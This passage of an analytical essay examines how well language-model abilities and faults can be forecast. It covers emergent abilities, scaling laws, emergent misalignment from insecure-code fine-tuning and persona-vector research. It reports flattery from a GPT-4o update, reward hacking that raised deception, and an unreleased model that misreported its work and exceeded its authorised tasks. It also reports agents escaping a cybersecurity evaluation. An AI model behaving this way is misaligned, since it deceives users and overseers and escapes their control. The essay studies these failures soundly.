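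Wei and colleagues' main claim is that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. They call the tasks still at chance "prime candidates for future emergence", but don't say which will improve or at what size. They found no clear pattern in the kinds of task on which scores jump, though jumps were relatively rare in arithmetic. Size also isn't the only factor. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where models more than twice as big had not, perhaps because it had better training data.

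### Ten tokens out of ten

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
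|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The model improves by three tokens between the first two rows, but its score rises only from about zero to 11%. It then improves by less than two tokens by the last row, and its score reaches 90%. Small tests can miss the early progress, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten.

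Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, even though the formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. The smooth improvement was partly built into the scoring, but the geometric pattern was a riskier prediction because it specified the shape of the decline.

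Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the listed jumps in BIG-Bench had appeared under one of two measures, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice grade. The multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability, even by a tiny margin, and nothing otherwise. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the tasks used those measures in the first place. The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reproduce photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they counted only the pictures whose error was below a fixed limit, the networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly.

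They did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the published examples were probably products of the analysis.

### Replies to the mirage argument

Jason Wei's first reply was that users need the strict score. His *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of a person who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares meeting a strict score to clearing a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumps may get steadily higher, but the athlete clears the hurdle only after reaching a certain height. Long reasoning is like a row of hurdles, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

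This is a good reason to care about strict scores, but it doesn't make them unpredictable. If someone could forecast *p* for a task, the formula would give the strict score too. The same blog post raises a harder problem, which is that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler steps until a model has solved it. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li made the related objection that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when.

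Wei's second reply was that some jumps remain under more lenient scoring. For three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer, Wei and colleagues tried every measure the benchmark offered, including some that reward partly correct answers, and the jump came at the same model size each time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that a version of ROUGE, one of those measures, falls sharply when a model makes slightly more errors. A task of converting phonetic symbols is a better example, because the loss on the right answers also bends suddenly.

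Multiple-choice questions are the hardest cases for the mirage argument. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. A model that gives 100% to one of four options at random averages 1.5, while one that gives 25% to each scores 0.75. Wei and colleagues saw something like this in three multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, their probabilities became less extreme, which lowered the loss on right and wrong options alike, and the two losses separated only at a certain size.

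Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, avoided this problem by measuring the probability that a model gives to the right option. Even on this smoother measure, performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam stayed at the level of guessing until the model's training loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

The mirage argument explains arithmetic and other exact-match tasks well, but some multiple-choice tasks poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

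### The same size with different luck

Both sides usually judge each model size by a single training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous one, the largest loss on any token of the answer.

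As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, except for an abrupt change between two layers and three. The most common score, however, jumped. Training one network at each size could therefore produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion weights, to random values, then trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion weights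 consistently reached that score with the 10% mixture. Resetting two layers is only a substitute for training a model from scratch 80 times, and the copies differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, not in their knowledge of the subjects.

If large models behave this way, a forecast near a threshold should be a probability, such as a 60% chance that a run will learn the skill. A developer who trains the model once could then learn little about whether the forecast was good.

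### Extending a curve

The formula for strict scoring suggests one way to forecast scores. The chance that a whole answer is right depends on the total loss over its tokens, so scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to total losses of 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22, regardless of the answer's length. If the loss on the task follows a power law in the number of weights, as the average loss does, the two smaller models determine the curve, which predicts a loss of 0.34 and a score of about 72% for the largest model. Extrapolating the scores in a straight line against the logarithm of size predicts only 32%.

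This is an after-the-fact illustration, and its forecast is sensitive to small errors in the smallest model's score. If that score was really 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast becomes 81%, and if it was 1.5%, the forecast becomes 63%. It also assumes that every question is equally hard. But it shows that scores can jump while the loss follows its usual trend.

In the 2023 report that contained its forecast of GPT-4's loss, OpenAI also used a curve of much the same shape to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. It based this forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very close for the group OpenAI plotted and nearly as close for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse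 than expected on the easiest problems.

Others first predict the loss, then convert it into accuracy. Meta did this in its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, using the loss on the right answers to a set of science questions, and slightly underestimated the largest model's accuracy. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues did the same in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), with small models that used 1% of the computing power of the two models they wanted to predict. Their forecasts on four multiple-choice tasks were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy.

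That is a good result by Meehl's standards. If any score from guessing to perfection was plausible beforehand, a miss of 2 points scores .97 on the corroboration index. If the small models' results had already narrowed the plausible range to 10 points, the same miss scores .80. But these methods work only when some small models already score above chance, because otherwise there is no rising curve to extend.

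Du and colleagues come closest to a general rule. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights and compared their training loss with their scores on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

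Du and colleagues report correlations, not errors of forecasts made in advance. The correlations range from −0.80 to nearly −1 and are generally weakest on the four tasks with a threshold, where a forecast would be most useful. The rule also holds only if the training text, tokenization and network design stay the same. A loss of 2.2 on another company's text could correspond to quite different abilities. Du and colleagues themselves conclude that nobody can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

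The shared figure of 2.2 could still become a risky prediction if someone chose a fifth hard task, said in advance that scores would start to rise at 2.2, and checked. They would first need a way to tell which tasks have a threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that this depends on difficulty, but they don't offer a measure of difficulty that is independent of the scores.

### Using a mechanism

To forecast an ability from its mechanism, a researcher would identify the computation that the task requires and work out when training will produce it. The nearest examples involve tiny networks. In the adding network, Nanda and colleagues could see the circuit growing before the test scores moved, but they couldn't forecast when the scores would jump. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes a similar result for networks that learn whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number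 of ones. The networks' error dropped suddenly, but the weights on the relevant bits had been growing more gradually.

Internal measurements can also change suddenly. Partly in response to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous measurements from inside small models and still found discontinuous behaviour. Changing the measure therefore doesn't guarantee an early warning.

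Knowledge of mechanisms is currently more useful for identifying what a network is too small to do. For example, a one-layer network can't form an induction head. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with a certain number of sequential steps may need at least about that many layers. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks, however wide, perfectly added numbers of the lengths they were trained on but never learned to add longer ones. Having more than one layer was only the minimum, and most networks did not succeed until they were considerably bigger.

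### What would count as a bridging law

A bridging law would have to predict a larger model's score on a task that nobody has yet used for fitting, from the loss and some independently measured facts about the task. The prediction should include a margin of error and, near a threshold, the probability of success. The law should also predict how the score would change with different training text or a different model design. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, it would supply the assumption that connects a measurement with a claim about an ability.

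Predicting a model's score from the computing power used to train it takes three steps. Scaling laws cover the first, from computing power to average loss. The second, from average loss to the loss on a particular task, is the weak one. Du and colleagues have measured this relationship for one training text, and Bhagia and colleagues have fitted curves that serve the same purpose for a few tasks, but neither group derived it from how networks learn. The third step, from the loss on an answer to the chance of getting the whole answer right, is mostly arithmetic when the answer must match exactly, though multiple-choice grades also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

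The theory of averages that Simon and colleagues hope for might explain the first link but not the second. Explaining the second would probably take a theory of which skills a text teaches and in what order. The argument that a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first is a start, but nobody can yet tell where a new task ranks among those patterns.

A forecast of a model's test score also assumes a particular way of prompting it. In tests that Wei and colleagues collected, telling LaMDA models to write out their steps improved their answers to mathematical problems only in models with about 68 billion weights or more. A forecast made before anyone had thought of that prompt would have been too low for the largest models, even if it had predicted their loss exactly. Later training can also make a forecast too low. Wei and colleagues mention a model with 1.3 billion weights that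 human raters preferred to much larger ones after its developers had trained it on people's feedback. Nobody could have predicted that preference from the model's loss at the end of the first stage of training.

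## Harmful behaviour after narrow training, and its later explanation

Later training can also make a model harmful in ways that neither its loss nor its earlier test scores indicate. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended, and "emergent" here means that the harm spread beyond the subject of the training, not that it appeared as models grew.

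### Insecure code

The training examples paired requests for Python programs with replies that contained vulnerable code, though none of the requests asked for a vulnerability. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the requests had asked for as teaching material. Neither showed the same broad effect. The second control is more informative because its code was also insecure, so the broad effect must have depended partly on the apparent reason for writing the code.

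Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that another copy of GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team had picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Using the first rate to predict the second would have overestimated it more than threefold.

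There is little evidence of what researchers expected before they saw the result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) mentions a pre-registered survey of AI safety experts under a heading about their failure to predict the effect, but this second-hand remark is weak evidence of what they expected.

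### Which models it affects

Other researchers have since found rates from a few per cent to about 40%. A reader's comment on the follow-up study's post, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, gives the rate for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Nadaf measured the rate for a smaller Qwen model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) covers a Llama model, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three kinds of bad advice.

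| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% (8 questions), 6% (48 questions) |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Insecure code | 4–5% on both sets |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | Insecure code | 1.8–5.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | Insecure code as teaching material | 4.5–8.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | Risky financial advice | 40.7% |
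| Three versions of one kind of model | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 26.8%, 34.5%, 27.3% |

The rows come from different questions and graders, so small differences between them mean little. But Nadaf used the same test for both kinds of insecure code and did not find the difference that defined the effect. The control model, trained on insecure code presented as teaching material, did no better than the other model and, if anything, did worse.

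Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. Since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment, they counted only the difference between a copy trained on insecure code and a copy trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with two random seeds each. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, showed the effect with both seeds, and three more showed it with one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, which fits the idea that larger models are more susceptible.

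The training method matters too. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on insecure code produced broad misalignment with LoRA, but not when all the weights were trained on the same data. A prediction that "language models trained on insecure code become misaligned" would therefore need auxiliary assumptions about model size, training method, random seed and the questions asked, and it would have failed for most of the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

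Schreiber and Goldstein think the cause is training for too long. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any measurable misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Stopping early is useful advice, but it requires a test that detects misalignment during training. Overtraining also doesn't explain why the extra steps led to threats and bad advice instead of, for example, gibberish.

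Some critics doubt that all of this behaviour should be called emergent misalignment. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a model trained on risky financial advice may offer more of it when someone asks "What is your wish?" Such a model has applied a narrow lesson too widely, which is different from becoming hostile to people in general. "Misalignment" is an open concept in Meehl's sense, and a single misalignment rate can count both behaviours.

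### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the problem also arose outside code. They trained copies of the model on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and each copy became broadly misaligned. Copies trained on correct advice did not.

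They then used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the models' activations in terms of 2.1 million features. They ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 test questions, ranked the features by how much more active they were in the misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. Next they added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it would cause misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether it would prevent them. Ten features worked well for both causing and preventing misaligned answers.

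The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones, from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on insecure code or harmful advice strengthens a bad character because that is an easy way to make such outputs more likely, and the model also picks up the character's other habits.

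Nobody had made this prediction before the misalignment appeared, and the search was designed to find features that tracked it. A feature chosen from 2.1 million because it rises with misalignment will distinguish misaligned models from others. The labels also depend on judgement. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which reuses the method, includes a step in which researchers pick features by hand and give priority to descriptions that mention things like toxic content or a mocking tone, so the resulting list is bound to look like a set of bad characters.

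Some of the evidence depended less on how the features had been selected. Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using models trained on obviously bad advice, but the toxic persona feature was also active in models trained on subtly bad advice. When they varied the proportion of bad examples in the data, misalignment appeared in their behavioural test once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, whereas the feature's activation rose substantially at 5%. They also trained a model by rewarding it for cheating on programming tasks. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active, and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

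These are real early warnings, but they came from models that had already been trained, and they showed only that something was wrong, not how often the model would misbehave. Wang and colleagues admit that their case was fairly easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it with a handful of questions, and were comparing models before and after a short period of training.

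### Persona vectors

Anthropic's researchers started with a trait they could name, such as evil or flattery. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how they prompted a model to show the trait, prompted it again to suppress the trait, and compared the activations. The difference between the averages is the persona vector:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To measure how strongly a reply expresses the trait, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) multiplies each of the reply's activations by the matching number in the vector and adds up the products:

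score = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) when the model plays an evil character and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). A reply with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, and one with (1, 4) scores 2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both conditions.

This lets researchers forecast the effect of fine-tuning from the data alone. They use the evil vector to score the replies in a proposed training set and the replies the model would have given to the same requests before fine-tuning. If the training replies score much higher, fine-tuning should push the model in that direction. Anthropic's researchers reported that this difference correlated with how strongly the trained model showed the trait.

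The directions seem to exist before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in a model's original training could still steer the finished model. Nadaf extracted directions from an untouched Qwen model by attributing the same replies to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

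Nadaf's test was riskier than OpenAI's search because it chose the directions without using a misaligned model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. A model that learns nothing from bad advice won't become broadly misaligned, whether or not the persona account is right, so the result supports that account less than it seems to.

Nadaf also used the first step of fine-tuning as a forecast, calculating for each question how much that step would favour a misaligned answer over an aligned one. The forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured over the next 375 steps. Most of this correlation arose because some questions are easier to shift than others by any training, including training on the teaching material. The method was therefore good at predicting which answers would move but poor at predicting whether a dataset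 was dangerous.

Other tests have found limits to what the vectors can do. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%, and that steering the model during training only partly prevented this. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that steering away from the persona during training on bad medical advice increased misalignment. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, did not have opposite directions inside the model. After a change common to all fine-tuning was removed, their directions were no more opposed than those of random pairs.

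### Distance instead of character

Li and colleagues think fine-tuning teaches a model to give bad answers to questions that resemble the training examples, and that this resemblance is visible in the model's activations before fine-tuning. They reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 other questions lay from that average. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

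This prediction is based on measurements made before training, but it is fairly loose. It ranks the questions without predicting how harmful any answer will be, or whether a particular model will become misaligned at all. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the best correlation and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions. Both choices make the result look stronger, although the pattern held across many layers.

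In a sharper test, Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Training on the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as training on the advice versions. If the model were inferring the author's character from the content, the format should have mattered less. They also extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model. In an Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

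Nadaf found that code and three kinds of advice share the same directions. The two findings may be compatible, since Nadaf studied directions that prompts bring out in a model without the narrow training, while Li and colleagues studied the changes that training made. But if training doesn't always use the directions that prompts bring out, a vector extracted by prompting predicts less reliably what training will do.

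Another explanation, from Anna Soligo and colleagues, is that general misalignment is easier to learn than a narrow fault. *Follow the Gradient* summarises their argument that the broad solution has a lower loss and is more stable. This could explain why harmful behaviour spreads without assuming that the model adopts a character, though it doesn't by itself predict how often a new model would misbehave.

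### Forecasting the rates

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did try to forecast rates. They averaged the activations that a training set produced in a model not yet trained on it, added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and used its answers as the forecast. Some of their training sets looked harmless but made a model prefer a particular animal, place or politician. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite. The last two columns apply Meehl's corroboration index to the forecast and to a rival forecast of no change, treating any rate from 0% to 100% as plausible beforehand.

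| Favourite | Before | Forecast | After training | Score for forecast | Score for "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | .96 | .83 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | .98 | .94 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | .24 | .11 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | .20 | .28 |

The forecast of Reagan's rate was in the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York City was in the wrong direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues also chose the multiple that gave the best result, so the forecasts were not fixed in advance. On the same model, their method predicted the rate of unsafe answers to within three percentage points after training on secure or insecure code. This was easy to do, because the rates changed by only five to seven points, and secure code did slightly more harm than insecure code.

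*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest test so far. They wrote more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. They got the answers by giving 17 models multiple-choice tests. They excluded the five most capable models and some of the datasets when building the forecaster.

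The forecaster combines four numbers in a simple equation: how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs, how strongly the new data encourage it, how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model already shows the fault. A language model estimates the second and third by reading the dataset. Given one case where the fault appeared and another where it didn't, the forecaster assigns a higher probability to the case where it appeared about 80% of the time. Leading AI models that forecast directly from a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

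These results closely resemble the older studies of clinicians. Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and asked it to make the forecast itself. The model identified which evidence mattered but combined it badly. It ranked the cases almost as well as the equation (78.5%), but its probabilities were much worse. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the equation got 0.134 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.206. The fault appeared in about 22% of cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, better than the model.

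Chen and colleagues included the third number because a broadly misaligned persona had been found to drive emergent misalignment, and the equation relies almost entirely on that number. The later explanation has therefore contributed to forecasts that could have been wrong, for models and data not used to build the equation. But the forecasts are a weak test of the explanation, because on almost any account, including Li and colleagues', data that encourage many kinds of misbehaviour should produce many kinds. The equation also uses no information about the mechanism inside the model, so it predicts misbehaviour without explaining it.

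The practical value of these forecasts is still uncertain. Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspect examples from an ordinary training set. This reduced misalignment on their multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in long simulated conversations was too small to be sure of. All their datasets had about 1,000 examples, far fewer than a developer would use to prepare a commercial model.

A numerical law may relate how often a fine-tuned model shows an unsafe persona on the subject it was trained on to how often it does so on other subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the two rates often fall on a straight line after a standard transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. If the line has a slope of one, for example, and a rate of 50% on the training subject goes with 16% elsewhere, then 84% on the training subject should go with 50% elsewhere.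 This is a point prediction that could fail. But the slope has to be measured for each training method, because it is steeper when training changes only the early layers than when it changes only the late ones. The rate on the training subject is also known only after the model has been trained.

### A flattering update

These experiments used small, artificial datasets, whereas commercial developers combine many kinds of data and rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that unexpectedly made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and began withdrawing it the following Monday. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a detailed account.

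Staff expected a "fairly subtle update" to GPT-4o, so they did little to announce it. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI said early on that it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, but it did not demonstrate this. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

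Before release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. User feedback and early use over the weekend made the problem clear. The account does not mention any examination of the model's activations.

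The formula measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery is one reason people like answers, so this is not a clear case of clinical judgement beating the formula. The testers noticed something the measurements did not show, which was valuable, but they did not identify it as flattery, and their remark would have fitted many other faults. OpenAI adopted a statistical remedy, adding a test for flattery to its release process, and a clinical one, promising to give more weight to testers' impressions.

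### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had expected a big improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

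The press accounts, which draw mainly on The Wall Street Journal, say behavioural tests revealed the problem. They mention no warning from the model's internals, and the public had not used the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its limits. In hindsight, this helps explain why the model erred in the direction it did, but OpenAI had evidently hoped to make it more persistent without making it worse at staying within its limits. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to investigate the cause and keep using the same base model, with training that rewards the right behaviour.

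### Trial and error, or good engineering

One reading of these cases is that the laboratories found out by trial what they could not work out in advance. OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights, knew exactly how it had trained the model, and had tested each change separately, but it still could not work out what the changes would do together. In its own account, OpenAI concedes that "we can't predict every issue" and that real-world use helps to reveal them. In the Astra case, the company had to look for a cause after seeing the effect, much as researchers did with emergent misalignment.

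The other reading is that mature engineering works this way. In a 2025 blog post, programmer Simon Willison compared the flattery account to a good report on a service outage, in which engineers explain what failed and change their procedures. OpenAI did change its procedures. It promised in 2025 that faults such as deception could block a release, and in 2026 it cancelled a release partly because of deception. Engineers don't expect to foresee every fault, and a company that finds one before its customers do has used its tests well.

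Both readings can be true, because good testing doesn't require good theory. Drug companies run careful trials because pharmacology can't reliably predict which compounds will help patients. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, calculate roughly where a wing should break before they bend it to breaking, and a large discrepancy would make them doubt the calculation. OpenAI's testing looks more like a drug trial, since its published accounts contain no comparable forecast of how often either model would flatter users or exceed its authority.

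A trial can also miss a fault that nobody thought to measure, as the GPT-4o tests did. Testing is also safe only if the system stays inside the test. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's agents had earlier escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's plan to reuse the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra offers a chance for a stronger test. If its investigation finds why the model exceeded its authority, staff should be able to predict roughly how often the retrained model will do so, and how much of its persistence on difficult tasks it will lose. A lower rate alone would be weak evidence that they had found the cause, since training that rewards staying within limits would probably lower it anyway.

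## Forecasts of AI progress that claim to rest on mechanisms

AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecasts the whole field over several years, a much wider scope than predicting how often one company's retrained model will exceed its authority in the next few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and soon become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly every mental task. The story has two endings, depending on what governments decide, and AI kills everyone in one of them.

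Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Part of its appeal was that the story came with supporting models and code, so readers could take its dates for the output of a calculation.

### What goes into the model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Its simpler method extends a trend in time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes four times out of five, and METR measures length by timing skilled people on the same tasks. The method starts from the horizon of a model released in early 2025 and doubles it repeatedly until it is long enough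 for a superhuman coder, assuming that AI speeds up the research along the way.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment between fitted trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Shape of the growth | Lifland: 45% steady doubling, 45% faster, 10% slower | Judgment |
| How much shorter each doubling gets, if growth is faster | 10% | Judgment |
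| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years; Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Judgment |
| Speed-up of software research from AI in early 2025 | 3% to 30% | Judgment |
| Speed-up once the superhuman coder exists | Lifland: 8.5 times; Jurkovic: 5.5 times | Judgment |
| Time to make the coder fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Fitted price trend, adjusted by judgment |
| Companies' lead over their own public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgment |

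None of these inputs comes from knowledge of how networks compute or learn. The forecast does contain a mechanism, since AI that helps with research should bring better AI sooner, but it concerns research companies rather than networks. Some of the judgments are also very loose, such as Lifland's range for the time horizon a superhuman coder needs, which runs from one month to 1,200 years.

Lifland puts more weight on the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, then adds time for each gap between those tasks and real work. One gap is working without a program that scores every attempt. To estimate this gap, Lifland guessed how many months of progress the scoring was worth, multiplied that by a guess at how much harder real tasks are, and reduced the result by a guess at how much of the gap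 earlier progress would have closed. A chatbot did the arithmetic and gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland's middle estimate was 6 months, Jurkovic's was 3, and the middle estimate from the professional forecasters they consulted was 18.

### A curve that reaches infinity

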